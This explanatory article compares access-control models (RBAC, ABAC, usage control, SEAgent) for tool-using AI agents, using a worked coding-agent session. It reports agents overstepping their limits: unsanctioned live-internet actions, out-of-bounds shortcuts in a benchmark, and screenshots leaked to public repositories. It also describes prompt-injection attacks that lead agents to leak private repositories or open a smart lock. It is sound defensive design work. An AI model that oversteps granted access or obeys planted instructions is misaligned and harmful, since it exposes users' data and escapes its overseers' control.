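# Role-based, attribute-based, relationship-based and just-in-time authorization for AI agents whose tasks change

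## Why an agent's permissions need to change during a task

Access control is the branch of computer security that determines who may do what to which resource, such as who may read a file, change a program or publish a new version of a website. The "who" has usually been a person, or a program whose steps a programmer wrote in advance. An AI agent fits neither description well, because it is a large language model that chooses its own steps towards a user's goal and revises them as results come back. It acts through tools, which are functions that read files, query databases, run code or send messages. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026, a growing share of them built to act rather than only to look things up.

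Administrators have four main ways of deciding what such an agent may do. Under role-based access control (RBAC), they attach permissions to roles, such as "developer", and assign users or agents to those roles. Attribute-based access control (ABAC) checks facts about the requester, action, resource and circumstances at each request. Relationship-based access control (ReBAC) grants permission based on links in a graph, such as "owner of" or "acts for". Just-in-time access grants a permission only when the agent requests and needs it, and revokes it afterwards. How well each one suits an agent depends largely on what happens when the work requires access nobody foresaw.

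### The basic terms

Authentication establishes who is making a request, while authorization decides whether that requester may do what it requested. Surapani and colleagues distinguish the two because they fail separately. An agent can prove its identity and present a valid token but still lack the authority for a given request.

A permission is one allowed operation on one resource, such as writing to repository A (a repository holds a project's code and its change history). A grant is a decision that gives an agent one or more permissions, usually under conditions and for a limited time. A credential is the token or key the agent uses to exercise the grant. Problems arise when a credential permits more than the grant does. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a user who lets an agent send one summary to one person, Alice. The system records that limit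 correctly but issues a credential that permits sending mail in general. The mail service would accept the credential and deliver the summary to anybody.

Authority is a wider term that covers everything the agent could do at a given moment with the permissions and credentials within its reach. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) includes whatever the agent can bring about through a tool server that holds its own credentials, so an agent's authority can exceed anything a person knowingly granted. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) describes this gap in a cybersecurity exercise at the UK AI Security Institute. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, including an attempt to contribute malicious code to a public project. They could do this without breaking out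 of the environment because it left more within their reach than its designers meant them to use.

Least privilege means that an agent should hold only the permissions its current work requires. In practice, permissions are much broader. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant connected to GitHub, the code-hosting service, through a common type of access token. The token gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can access. To summarise one repository's open issues (bug reports and requests), the assistant needs two read-only tools on that repository. Parkinson and colleagues also cite a study of 447,000 GitHub workflows (automated jobs), which found that 99.8% had more permissions than they needed.

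*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) traces the ideal of least privilege for each task to Saltzer and Schroeder in 1975. Companies settled for assigning privileges by role because nobody could reset a person's access for every task. This is less of an obstacle for AI agents, because their tasks arrive as text that a machine can process. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) goes further and calls for an agent's scope to adjust "as the task evolves".

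### The path of a tool call

Suppose an agent needs to read the log of a failed build in repository A.

1. The program that hosts the model has already listed the available tools in the model's input. The model produces a structured call: the name of a tool and its arguments. So far this is only text, a proposal.
2. The host passes the call to the policy enforcement point, the component that stands before the tool or resource. It holds the call back and sends a description of it (which agent, for which user, which operation, which resource) to the policy decision point.
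3. The policy decision point compares the description with the rules. It may need further facts, such as whether the user still works on the project, and gets them from attribute sources, the systems or people that supply such values. It returns an answer: allow or deny.
4. If the answer is "allow", the enforcement point releases the call with a suitable credential. GitHub checks the credential against its own rules and returns the log. If the answer is "deny", the agent receives a refusal and can propose something else.
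5. The log enters the model's context, the body of text from which the model works out its next step.

The OpenID Foundation's *Authorization API 1.0* standardises the exchange between enforcement point and decision point, so that products from different suppliers can work together. It doesn't prescribe a policy language, so an organisation can use roles, attributes or relationships behind the same interface and switch later without rebuilding every tool.

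These checks protect only what passes through them. Security engineers call the requirement that every access be checked "complete mediation", and agents make it hard to meet. A token kept by a tool server or left in a configuration file provides a way to bypass the enforcement point. Approval for one step also does not extend to the next. As Zhou and Zhang note, access to a document need not include authority to send it anywhere.

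### Why agents differ from ordinary programs

Programmers fix an ordinary program's calls in code, so an administrator can work out beforehand what it will access. A user who delegates work to an agent typically states a goal without specifying the steps. Zhou and Zhang call the resulting plan incomplete because the agent may discover a resource, or switch to another tool, only after examining intermediate results. For example, an agent repairing a build has to read the log before it can identify the faulty library. The initial grant has to allow that discovery and still limit what the agent does with what it finds.

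An agent can sometimes reach the same goal through plans that need different permissions. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an agent preparing a report. It could process the approved records locally, or retrieve a broader dataset and send it to an outside analysis service. If both plans produce an adequate report, the more intrusive one may need every permission it uses, even though the task can be done without them. Methods for predicting what a task needs have to account for these alternatives, and an approval given for an early version of a plan may no longer fit when the plan changes.

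An agent chooses its next step from a single body of text that can include the user's instructions, a company directory and a stranger's comment, whereas conventional systems keep their control logic apart from untrusted data. In another of Zhou and Zhang's cases, a trusted directory identifies Alice as the partner contact whom the grant already covers, while a retrieved document contains a request to copy in Bob as well. Both reach the model as text relevant to the task. The directory entry only fills in a detail that the grant left open, but adding Bob would require a wider grant, which a document has no authority to give.

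### Task change and task drift

A task change is a legitimate shift in what the user's task requires that the agent discovers while working. Task drift occurs when the agent's actions depart from what the user asked, through error or planted instructions. *Get my drift?* (Abdelnabi, Fay et al., 2024) used "task drift" for deviations caused by text from outside sources. For authorization, the term must also cover the agent's own errors, because agents stray even without an attacker.

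*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents exceed their bounds when a shortcut is available. Each of its 648 tasks has a permitted route that is sufficient but laborious, and a tempting shortcut that is out of bounds. In the paper's example, an agent drafting a follow-up email already has the contact record it needs, but it also searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox to enrich the draft. Of the 13 models tested, six completed at least 90% of their tasks, and those six went out of bounds in 43% to 61% of runs. On 86% of tasks, at least one run finished the job within bounds, so those shortcuts were avoidable. Since every task contained a temptation, the rates do not estimate how often agents stray in ordinary use. A low rate can also be misleading, since the model that strayed in only 3% of runs completed only 27% of its tasks.

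Such cases also occur in ordinary use. In *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, Markovic (2026) reports on a study by security researchers at Glow Labs of how agents document their work. Developers had asked coding agents to prove that a fix to a user interface worked. GitHub accepts image uploads for code review only through a browser, and coding agents work from the command line, so some of them posted the screenshots to public repositories instead. The leaks affected more than 300 organisations. At one manufacturer, the agent did what it took the task to require by creating a public repository in the developer's personal account and posting screenshots of a utility company's billing records there.

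The central difficulty is that task change and task drift both reach the authorizer as a request for something new, and it must allow the change and refuse the drift. An agent working in repository A might request read access to repository B because the fault it is tracing lies in a library there. The same agent might request read access to repository C because it followed an instruction in a planted comment. The user, the operation and the form of the request are identical, and the agent has never accessed either repository before. Only the reasons differ, and they are recorded in the agent's context, part of which an attacker may have written. For this situation, Parkinson and colleagues recommend that any explanation shown to an approving owner come from facts the credential issuer holds, such as the task and the permissions requested, and not from the agent's own account.

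Detecting the drift inside the model would solve part of the problem. Abdelnabi and colleagues compared models' internal activations before and after they processed outside text. Across six models, a simple classifier then separated clean text from text with an injected task, scoring above 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. But this kind of detector is designed to detect instructions that arrive from outside, and the tasks that Cao and colleagues built contain none.

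### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection means planting instructions in content the agent reads, which it may then follow as if the user had given them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that the weakness persists because a language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far and enforces no boundary between instructions and data. Training and filtering make attacks less likely to succeed, but David C doubts that they will ever remove the risk and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes a compiler (a program that translates code) at the computing company Tymshare.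 The compiler was allowed to write files in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. When a user told it to send debugging output to a file in that directory that held the company's billing records, the operating system let the compiler overwrite them. The compiler had both its own authority and its user's, and could not specify which one it was using for a given action. An agent that reads a stranger's text while holding its user's credentials is in much the same position, which is why David C emphasizes ordinary, deterministic controls that limit what the system can do once the model has been fooled.

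### A coding agent's hour

The four models can be compared on the same numbers using an invented session in which a coding agent works for a developer for 60 minutes. The agent could be given six permissions: read A, write A, read B, write B, read C, and deploy to staging (a test copy of the live service).

| Minutes | Work | Permissions needed | Permission-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | Summarising the issues in A | read A | 1 × 10 = 10 |
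| 10–30 | Fixing the build | read A, write A | 2 × 20 = 40 |
| 30–45 | Continuing the fix, which involves a shared library in B | read A, write A, read B | 3 × 15 = 45 |
| 45–60 | Deploying the result to staging | read A, deploy | 2 × 15 = 30 |
| Total | | | 125 |

Permission-minutes are the number of permissions an agent holds multiplied by the minutes it holds them. The session requires 125. An agent that held all six permissions for the whole hour would hold 360, an excess of 235. Even if the developer knew at the outset exactly which four permissions the session would use, and granted only those for the hour, the agent would hold 240, an excess of 115. Only a grant that changes during the session can remove that excess. Excess and shortfall have to be counted minute by minute, because an agent could hold 125 permission-minutes in total and still hold permissions at the wrong times.

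During the first ten minutes, the agent reads an issue in A that contains a planted instruction to copy private repository C to a public place. That text can stay in its context for the rest of the hour, including after minute 30, when the agent finds that the fault involves B and its task changes. No part of the work requires permission to read C, and without that permission the agent cannot copy it.

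Researchers have carried out attacks of this kind on real products. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) showed that a malicious issue could make an agent leak data from private repositories. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reported that researchers at Noma Security used a crafted issue in a public repository to make GitHub's own agent feature publish a file from a private one in a public comment. The workflow they tested had read access to other repositories in the organisation, which the agent did not need in order to answer an issue.

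Permission-minutes measure exposure, not harm. Read A for the full hour adds 60 to the total and read C for one minute adds only 1, yet that minute could be enough to leak the private code. Parkinson and colleagues propose a related measure, authority-time, and give the same warning about limits on exposure, because a disclosure can happen in seconds. They also suggest weighting operations by type, such as 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. These weights would distinguish write A from read A, but would treat read A and read C the same because they reflect what an operation can change, not how confidential the resource is.

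## Role-based access control and role activation

Under RBAC, users hold permissions only through their roles, so a user who changes jobs gets different access by changing roles. Ferraiolo and Kuhn formalised the idea at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in *Role-Based Access Controls* (1992). They argued against relying on systems that let users decide who else may open the files they control, because in a hospital or a bank the organisation owns the records. They wanted access to depend on a person's job instead. For example, a doctor may prescribe medicine but may not pass that power to a nurse.

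*Role-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues, 1996) arranged the existing variants into a family, with a minimal core that designers can extend with hierarchies and constraints. *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) drew on both lines of work and became an American National Standards Institute (ANSI) standard in 2004. According to ANSI's *Role Based Access Control (RBAC), INCITS 359*, the current edition dates from 2012 and was reaffirmed in 2022.

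### How the model decides a request

The core model consists of users, roles, sessions and permissions, each permission being a pair such as (write, repository A). Two relations hold the policy:

- User assignment, UA ⊆ USERS × ROLES, is a set of pairs that each put one user in one role.
- Permission assignment, PA ⊆ PERMISSIONS × ROLES, is a set of pairs that each attach one permission to one role.

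A user can have many roles and a role many users, and permissions and roles combine just as freely. A session is a period of work that belongs to one user throughout. During it, the user activates some or all of the roles that UA lists for them. For a session s:

- roles(s) ⊆ {r : (user(s), r) ∈ UA}. Every active role is one that the session's user holds.
- permissions(s) = ⋃ {p : (p, r) ∈ PA}, taken over every r in roles(s). The session has all the permissions of its active roles and no others.

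The policy decision point decides a request by running the standard's CheckAccess function, which takes a session, an operation and an object. It returns true if PA assigns the permission for that operation on that object to at least one of the session's active roles, and false otherwise.

Suppose an administrator defines three roles for the coding agent: Reader (read A, B and C), Developer (write A and B) and Releaser (deploy to staging). The agent holds all three, and at minute 20 it has Reader and Developer active. It can write to A because PA lists that permission under Developer, but it can't deploy because Releaser is inactive. It can also write to B, although it won't need B for another ten minutes and will never need to write to it. CheckAccess allows this because it compares requests with active roles and has no information about the task.

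How much a role restricts its holder depends on how finely the administrator defines the permitted operations. Ferraiolo and Kuhn assigned transactions to roles, where each transaction is a program bound to the data it may use. In their example, a bank teller records deposits and an accounting supervisor enters corrections. Both jobs need the same read and write access to the same files, so a system that controlled only reading and writing could not distinguish between them. Similarly, a role that lets an agent "comment on this issue" restricts it far more than one that lets it "write to this repository", provided the agent cannot obtain the broader credential that the commenting tool uses.

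### Hierarchies and separation of duty

Administrators often arrange roles in a hierarchy so they don't have to list shared permissions again for each role. The hierarchy is a partial order, written r₁ ≥ r₂, in which the senior role r₁ has all the permissions of the junior role r₂. Sandhu and colleagues give the example of a project supervisor role that inherits from both the programmer and test engineer roles. An agent running with the supervisor role active would therefore have the permissions of all three. But their model also lets the supervisor open a session with only the programmer role active, which would be a better session for an agent.

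The direction of inheritance is easy to get wrong. In *A Critique of the ANSI Standard on Role Based Access Control*, Li, Byun and Bertino found that the standard's formula for a role's permissions reversed the order. A product that followed the formula literally would give junior roles their seniors' permissions.

Separation of duty prevents one person from completing a sensitive operation alone, for example by both requesting and approving a payment. The standard expresses it as a pair (rs, n), where rs is a set of roles and n is a number from 2 to the size of that set. Under static separation, no user may hold n or more of the roles in rs. A company with four purchasing roles might set n to 3, so an employee could hold any two of them. Under dynamic separation, a user may hold all the roles, but no session may have n or more of them active at once. Ferraiolo and colleagues describe a cashier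 who is also a cashier supervisor. To approve corrections to a cash drawer, this person must first drop the cashier role, which forces the drawer to close.

Dynamic separation with the pair ({Developer, Releaser}, 2) would stop the coding agent from having write and deploy permissions at the same time, but the agent could still change A at minute 40, switch roles at minute 45 and deploy its own change, as it does in the example session. Ferraiolo and Kuhn had described a stricter dynamic rule, under which one person may act in both payment roles but may not authorize a payment they initiated. Enforcing it requires a record of who took the earlier step. The standard's formula also applies to each session separately, so an agent that could open a second session could have Developer active in one and Releaser in the other.

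Static separation avoids both problems by reserving the Releaser role for a different user. Sandhu and colleagues warned that it fails when one person has two user identifiers. A developer creates the same situation by running one agent as Developer and another as Releaser. Both agents follow the same person's instructions, and the same planted text could reach both.

### Who may activate a role

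Ferraiolo et al. and Sandhu et al. both noted that a "user" in RBAC could be an autonomous agent, but restricted the term to humans for simplicity. Activation is the part of RBAC that can follow a changing task. In the core model of Sandhu et al., users activate and drop roles at their own discretion, so someone with a powerful role can keep it inactive until a task calls for it. This limits the damage from mistakes but offers little protection against a malicious user, who can also activate the role.

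The standard's function for activating a role, AddActiveRole, checks that the user, the role and the session exist, that the session belongs to the user, and that the user holds the role. In a system with dynamic separation of duty, it also checks the separation-of-duty constraints. None of these checks involves the task. If the coding agent can call the function itself, an attacker who controls the agent through a planted instruction can make it do so. The agent's authority then extends to every role it could activate, and a count of permission-minutes based on active roles understates what the attacker could use.

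Surapani and colleagues distinguish five layers of participant whose authority matters: the human user, the operator that deploys the agent, the main agent that plans the work, any sub-agents, and the tools. They do not assume the main agent is trustworthy, and want its proposed actions checked against policy and what the human delegated. Applied to roles, this means an agent may request a role, but the user, or software under the operator's control, should activate it.

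In the example, the developer would have to confirm two activations after the start, Developer at minute 10 and Releaser at minute 45. This is a small burden, but it grows as roles become narrower. The operator's software could instead activate Releaser automatically once the project's tests pass. A comment in an issue cannot directly change a test result, but an agent with write access to A may be able to edit the tests, so the operator would have to store them where the agent cannot write.

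The roles available to the agent also depend on whose session it uses. If the session belongs to the developer, the agent has access to all the developer's roles, which may cover years of accumulated projects. If the agent has its own account, the operator can assign it fewer roles, but the core model then cannot record which person the agent is acting for.

Some systems have no activation step. Li and colleagues pointed to enterprise products, including IBM Tivoli and SAM Jupiter, that used roles to configure accounts and access lists in other systems. People worked in those systems directly, so the product had no session in which to switch a role off. Where sessions do exist, the standard has the system activate a default set of roles when a session opens. If the default includes every role the agent holds, the agent starts with all its permissions and keeps them until something drops a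 role or ends the session, unless the system adds time limits to roles.

### The coding agent's hour under roles

The table shows how many permissions the agent holds in each period under four arrangements. The session itself requires 125 permission-minutes.

| Arrangement | 0–10 | 10–30 | 30–45 | 45–60 | Permission-minutes | Unneeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One role with all six permissions | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 360 | 235 |
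| Reader, Developer and Releaser, activated when required | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 265 | 140 |
| The same, with separate roles for reading A and B and none for C | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 160 | 35 |
| One exactly fitting role for each period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 125 | 0 |

With the three roles, the total is (3 × 10) + (5 × 20) + (5 × 15) + (4 × 15) = 265 permission-minutes. Activation saves 95 permission-minutes compared with the single role, because Developer is inactive for 25 minutes and Releaser for 45. The remaining excess of 140 comes from read C for the whole hour (60), read B for the 45 minutes in which the agent doesn't need it (45), and write B for the 35 minutes that Developer is active (35). Activating roles at the right times cannot make up for roles whose permissions fit the work badly, and here the total is even slightly higher than the 240 permission-minutes the agent would hold if it kept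 the session's four necessary permissions for the full hour.

Permission to read C is the most dangerous part of the excess access. The Reader role is active from the first minute, so the agent can already read this private repository when it encounters the planted instruction. If A is public, the Developer role completes the attack path at minute 10 by letting the agent copy what it read in C into A. CheckAccess would allow both steps because it decides each request separately. Sandhu and colleagues explicitly placed the control of sequences of operations outside the scope of RBAC, to be added by other means.

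The task change at minute 30 causes no delay only because Reader already covers B. If the fault had led to a fourth repository, D, the agent could not have read it by activating any of its assigned roles. An administrator would have had to assign the agent another role or add a permission to one it already held. Adding the permission would also have let everyone else with that role read D.

### Role explosion

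Splitting Reader by repository reduces the total to 160 and removes C, but it requires a separate reading role for every repository, and the Developer role is still too broad. An organisation that wants one role to fit each task exactly has to divide roles further. Each permission is either in a role or not, so n independent permissions allow 2ⁿ combinations. The six permissions in the example allow 64, including the empty set. The coding assistant that Parkinson and colleagues describe has about 40 tools. If each tool counts as one permission, there are 2⁴⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 trillion, even without distinguishing between repositories.

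This is an upper limit, and most combinations would never match a real task. The example session uses only four of its 64. An administrator who knew those four in advance could define a role for each and reach exactly 125, as the last row of the table shows. But administrators design roles before the agent starts work, and the agent discovers which combination it needs as it works. Kuhn, Coyne and Weil (2010) note in *Adding Attributes to Role-Based Access Control* that working out a role structure can take many months.

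Kuhn and colleagues derive the same growth from the conditions for access. Ten yes-or-no conditions, such as whether a request arrives during working hours, could require 2¹⁰ = 1,024 roles. If four of the conditions, such as those on a person's position or office, rarely change, an organisation needs at most 2⁴ = 16 roles for those four and at most 2⁶ = 64 rules for the other six.

Because a session combines the permissions of all its active roles, an administrator could avoid the explosion by defining one role per permission. The coding agent would then need only six roles, and activating the right ones at each stage would also reach 125. But such roles no longer group permissions, so whoever activates them has to work out the exact set for each step, which is the work that roles were meant to save.

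Letting a session combine roles freely also makes a system harder to check. Li and colleagues argue that the standard should accommodate systems that allow only one active role per session, so that a reviewer can examine each role alone rather than every possible combination. The administrator of the coding agent would then again need more roles, because "Reader and Developer" and "Reader and Releaser" would each have to be defined as a separate role. The total would stay at 265, but the agent could not combine Developer and Releaser in one session unless somebody created a role for that.

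### The case for roles

Roles are better suited to limiting what an agent may ever do than to adjusting its permissions as its task changes. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) makes this distinction in a guide to building agents that plan before they act. It recommends giving the acting component only the tool for its current step. For example, the component has a calculator while it calculates a total, and receives the email tool only when it reaches the step of sending the result. A role would determine which kinds of action the agent may perform at all. The paper describes the frameworks CrewAI and LangGraph as supporting step-by-step control of tools, but reports that CrewAI had not yet implemented RBAC at the time of writing.

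Roles suit agents partly because they are stable. Sandhu and colleagues cite a NIST study of 28 organisations, which indicated that a role's permissions change more slowly than its membership. Agents fit this pattern, since an organisation may start and stop thousands of them while the jobs it gives them stay much the same. An administrator can examine the Reader role once and reuse it for every agent that only needs to read.

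Roles also make it easier to find out what an agent could do. Sandhu and colleagues explain that an administrator can easily list a Unix group's members but generally has to search the entire file system to find out what the group may access. In a role system, both should be easy to find. Ferraiolo and colleagues made listing a role's users mandatory but listing its permissions optional, so products vary. The optional function is worth requiring in a product for agents, because the list of permissions shows how much damage a compromised agent could do.

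Finally, text in the agent's context cannot directly change its roles. UA and PA are stored outside the model, and Sandhu and colleagues reserve changes to them for separate administrative roles. A planted comment may persuade the coding agent to request a role, but it cannot add a pair to UA unless the agent has administrative permissions or the comment also deceives an administrator. This protects only permissions that the agent's roles exclude. While Reader includes read C, an attacker can exploit that permission without changing UA or PA. Once an administrator removes read C from Reader, the agent cannot regain it by activating any of its three roles, even if the attacker controls every activation.

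## Attribute-based access control and per-request decisions

Attribute-based access control (ABAC) rules can test the circumstances of each request directly, whereas under RBAC somebody has to switch roles whenever the work changes. NIST's *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014) defines ABAC as access control that grants or denies each request based on attributes of the subject (the requester) and the object (the resource), environment conditions such as the time, and policies written in terms of these. An attribute is a name with a value, such as "department = cardiology".

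### Rules as functions of attributes

In its simplest form, a rule is a Boolean function, which returns true or false:

permit(s, r, a, e) ∈ {true, false}

Here s stands for the subject's attributes, r for the resource's, a for the action and e for the environment. Hu and colleagues show how adding attributes narrows a rule. A coarse rule lets employees read file X, a finer one lets only those working on project A read it, and an even finer one limits them to office hours. To get the same effect in a role system, somebody or something would have to switch a role on every morning and off every evening. ABAC can still use roles, because a role can be one of the subject's attributes. Hu and colleagues, two of whom formalised RBAC in 1992, describe RBAC as in some ways a special case of ABAC.

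Authorities differ on whether actions have their own attributes. Hu and colleagues say they do not, because operations such as read and write are a fixed set of values. The Extensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML), a policy language from the standards body OASIS, gives attributes to actions as well as to subjects and resources. XACML's approach suits agents better because a tool call carries arguments, and sending an email to Alice differs from sending one to anybody. OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft successor to XACML, keeps the same categories but no longer ties policies to the XML format.

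### A policy for the coding agent's hour

Suppose the operator keeps a task register, a small database outside the agent's reach that records the current stage of every task. The example session is task 417. Its stage is "summarise" from the start, "fix" from minute 10, "fix-library" from minute 30 and "release" from minute 45. Four rules are enough:

```
This policy applies when task = 417.

R1  permit  read A             at every stage
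R2  permit  write A            if stage = fix or fix-library
R3  permit  read B             if stage = fix-library
R4  permit  deploy to staging  if stage = release
```

ABAC does not have to grant permissions in advance, so a permission counts as held in any minute when the policy would allow a request for it. R1 is in force for 60 minutes, R2 for 35, and R3 and R4 for 15 each. The total is 60 + 35 + 15 + 15 = 125 permission-minutes, which is what the session requires, and each permission is available in the minutes when the work needs it.

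One fitting role per period also reached 125, but an administrator had to define those roles for this session. Attribute rules can be more general. If the register also records each task's main repository and any library it involves, R2 can permit writing to "the task's main repository" without naming A. The same four rules then work for every build repair in the company. If a fault led to repository D, somebody would only have to change one entry in the register, not the policy.

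The result depends on accurate stage values. If the register changed to "release" at minute 50 instead of minute 45, the agent could write to A and read B for five minutes too long, an excess of 10 permission-minutes. It also couldn't deploy during those five minutes, a shortfall of 5. The total would be 130, close enough to the ideal to hide both errors.

### One decision, step by step

At minute 32, the agent asks to read a source file in B. In a system built on XACML, the decision would go roughly as follows:

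1. The enforcement point reports the agent, the action (read), the resource (B) and the task identifier. The host program set this identifier when the task began, so the agent cannot choose another.
2. A component called the context handler translates the report into a standard format. The decision point then looks for policies that apply to the request and finds the one for task 417.
3. The rules test the stage, which the request does not include. The decision point asks the context handler for it, and the context handler fetches "fix-library" from the task register, which is the attribute source.
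4. The decision point evaluates the rules. R3 is true and returns "Permit". The other three concern different actions or resources and return "NotApplicable".
5. The decision point combines these results and returns "Permit", perhaps with obligations, which are duties such as recording the access. The enforcement point releases the call only if it can carry these out.

XACML requires the decision point to use the same fetched value throughout an evaluation, so a decision cannot mix the old and new stages if the stage changes during step 4.

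Rules can also conflict. Suppose the company adds R5, which denies writes to A during a release freeze, and the agent tries to write to A at minute 20, during a freeze. R2 returns "Permit" and R5 returns "Deny". The policy writer selects a combining algorithm to resolve such conflicts. The agent can write under "permit-overrides" but not under "deny-overrides". Under "first-applicable", the first rule that applies determines the result, so the agent can write unless R5 is listed before R2. A fourth algorithm combines whole policies and returns "Indeterminate", meaning that the decision point could not decide, if more than one policy applies.

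Deny-overrides is the natural choice where prohibitions have to hold, but an administrator who ends the policy with a rule that denies everything else would stop the agent completely, because that rule is true for every request and would override all four permissions. The default refusal can come from the enforcement point instead. OASIS describes a "deny-biased" enforcement point, which allows access only on an explicit "Permit" and treats every other answer as a refusal.

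If the task register is down at minute 32, the stage value is missing, and R3's result depends on whether the policy writer marked the stage as an attribute that must be present. If so, R3 returns "Indeterminate". If not, which is the default in XACML, the test fails and R3 returns "NotApplicable". A deny-biased enforcement point refuses the request in both cases, so the agent has to wait for the register.

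For R5, a missing value can have the opposite effect. If the freeze status is missing and the policy writer did not mark it as required, R5 does not apply and R2 lets the agent write during the freeze. OASIS warns about this with the example of a policy that permits access unless the subject is a credit risk, since anyone who can keep that fact from the decision point gets access. OASIS recommends avoiding such negative rules where possible. The coding agent's administrator could drop R5 and add "and freeze = off" to R2, so that the agent can write only when the freeze status is known to be off.

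### Attributes that change through use

The rules so far don't take into account what the agent has already done, so an agent that has just read a private repository receives the same answers as one that has read nothing. Security officers traditionally assign attributes, and only administrative action can change them (Park, Zhang and Sandhu, 2004, *Attribute Mutability in Usage Control*). *The UCONABC Usage Control Model* (Park and Sandhu, 2004) proposed usage control, in which using a resource can also change an attribute and checks can continue after access has begun.

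Park and Sandhu's model covers authorizations (tests on attributes of the subject and object), obligations (things the subject has to do) and conditions (facts about the environment). A system can check each of these before or during use. Attributes can stay fixed or change before, during or after use. That gives 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 combinations, of which they consider 16 useful in practice. In their payment example, a music library that bills by the hour can add up the time after each track, but one that draws on prepaid credit has to reduce and check the balance while the music plays to prevent overspending.

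For an agent, the most useful case is a high-watermark policy, which Park and Sandhu list among the policies their model can enforce. Give public repositories level 0 and private ones level 1, and let the session have a level h that starts at 0. Two rules then apply:

- Before the agent reads resource r, the system sets h to max(h, level(r)).
- The agent may write to resource r only if level(r) ≥ h.

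Suppose A is public, C is private, and the agent has the broad Reader and Developer roles. The planted instruction makes the agent read C, which raises h to 1. When the agent tries to copy C's code into A, the system refuses because A has level 0. CheckAccess would have allowed both steps. h must stay at 1 as long as any text from C remains in the agent's context.

This protection can block legitimate work. If the shared library in B is also private, reading it at minute 30 raises h to 1, and the agent cannot write to A for the remaining 15 minutes of the fix. The session falls 15 permission-minutes short even without an attack. The rule is based on what the agent has seen, regardless of whether the fix would reveal any of it. Somebody would have to review the change and release it.

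Checks during use matter for operations that take time. If the agent starts a ten-minute deployment at minute 58, a check made only at the start lets it run until minute 68. A system that keeps checking can stop the deployment when the session ends, though this might leave staging half updated. Short operations, such as reading one file, leave little to interrupt, so checking each request is usually enough.

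Usage control is harder to build than ordinary ABAC. The attribute source has to accept changes as well as supply values, and Park and Sandhu note that it must do so in a trusted way. Simultaneous requests are another problem. If a task allows one deployment and the system counts deployments in an attribute, it could approve two simultaneous requests while the count is still zero, unless it locks the count while it decides. *Specifying a Usage Control System* treats concurrency as one of the main challenges and concludes that continuous authorization makes a system's intended behaviour significantly more complex to specify.

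### SEAgent: rules about where information has been

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply attribute rules to the path that information takes through a system of agents in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*. They define privilege escalation as any action outside the smallest set that the user's query requires, but concede that this set is usually not known in advance. Their system, SEAgent, therefore labels the parts of the agent system and blocks dangerous flows between them, rather than trying to work out what each task needs.

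The labels are attributes with a few possible values:

- A tool has five: what it acts on (local, external or physical), what it does (read, write or execute), how sensitive the operation is (low, moderate or high), whether its output is trusted or unfiltered, and whether that output is general or personal.
- An agent is trusted or unfiltered.
- A database from which agents retrieve text is trusted or unfiltered, and general or personal.

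Ji and colleagues would prefer developers to assign the labels, since they know how their tools work. For the benchmarks, a language model proposed labels and people corrected them.

While the agents work, SEAgent builds a directed graph. Its nodes are users, agents, tool calls and databases, and its edges show where information has gone. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to read a new text message. The message contains an instruction to have another agent uninstall Slack, the workplace messaging app. The first agent passes this on, which adds an edge to the second agent, and the second agent's attempt to uninstall the app adds another. Before the tool runs, SEAgent compares the graph with its rules. Each rule gives a path to look for, the labels that have to match, and an action: allow, deny or ask the user. Ji and colleagues tested four rules, all of which deny:

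| Information comes from | It later reaches |
|---|---|
| A tool with external, unfiltered output | A tool that writes or executes, with moderate or high sensitivity |
| A highly sensitive tool with personal output | The tool that sends email |
| An unfiltered database | Any tool above low sensitivity |
| An unfiltered agent | Any tool above low sensitivity |

The last rule also covers confused deputies, because the path may run through other agents. Ji and colleagues demonstrate this with a web search agent whose hidden instructions make it ask a trusted smart-lock agent to open the front door. The search agent has no access to the lock itself, but SEAgent still blocks the request because it travels from an unfiltered agent to a highly sensitive tool.

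SEAgent checks rules from most to least specific and applies the first one that matches. If none matches, it allows the call, the reverse of the deny-biased arrangement. A round consists of one user request and everything the agents do in response. After each round, SEAgent clears the graph and the agents' context, but a separate memory keeps earlier queries and tool results. When a language model selects some of these for the next round, SEAgent restores their links in the graph, so the reused text keeps its recorded history.

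Ji and colleagues used four benchmarks, two for security and two for usefulness:

| Benchmark | Test | Result with SEAgent | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | 80 tools, with instructions planted in tool output and, in an extension, in databases | 0% of attacks succeeded | 7% to 80% without protection, depending on the type of attack |
| AgentDojo | 74 tools for banking, Slack, travel and office work, with planted instructions | 0% of attacks succeeded | 39.14% without protection |
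| API-Bank | 52 tools and 214 ordinary tasks | False positives in 0% of tasks with one or two tools and 5.13% of those with three or more | 5% to 18% for IsolateGPT, an earlier defence |
| AWS | Teams of agents handling 30 travel and 30 mortgage tasks | 74% and 63% of goals met | 72% and 52% without SEAgent |

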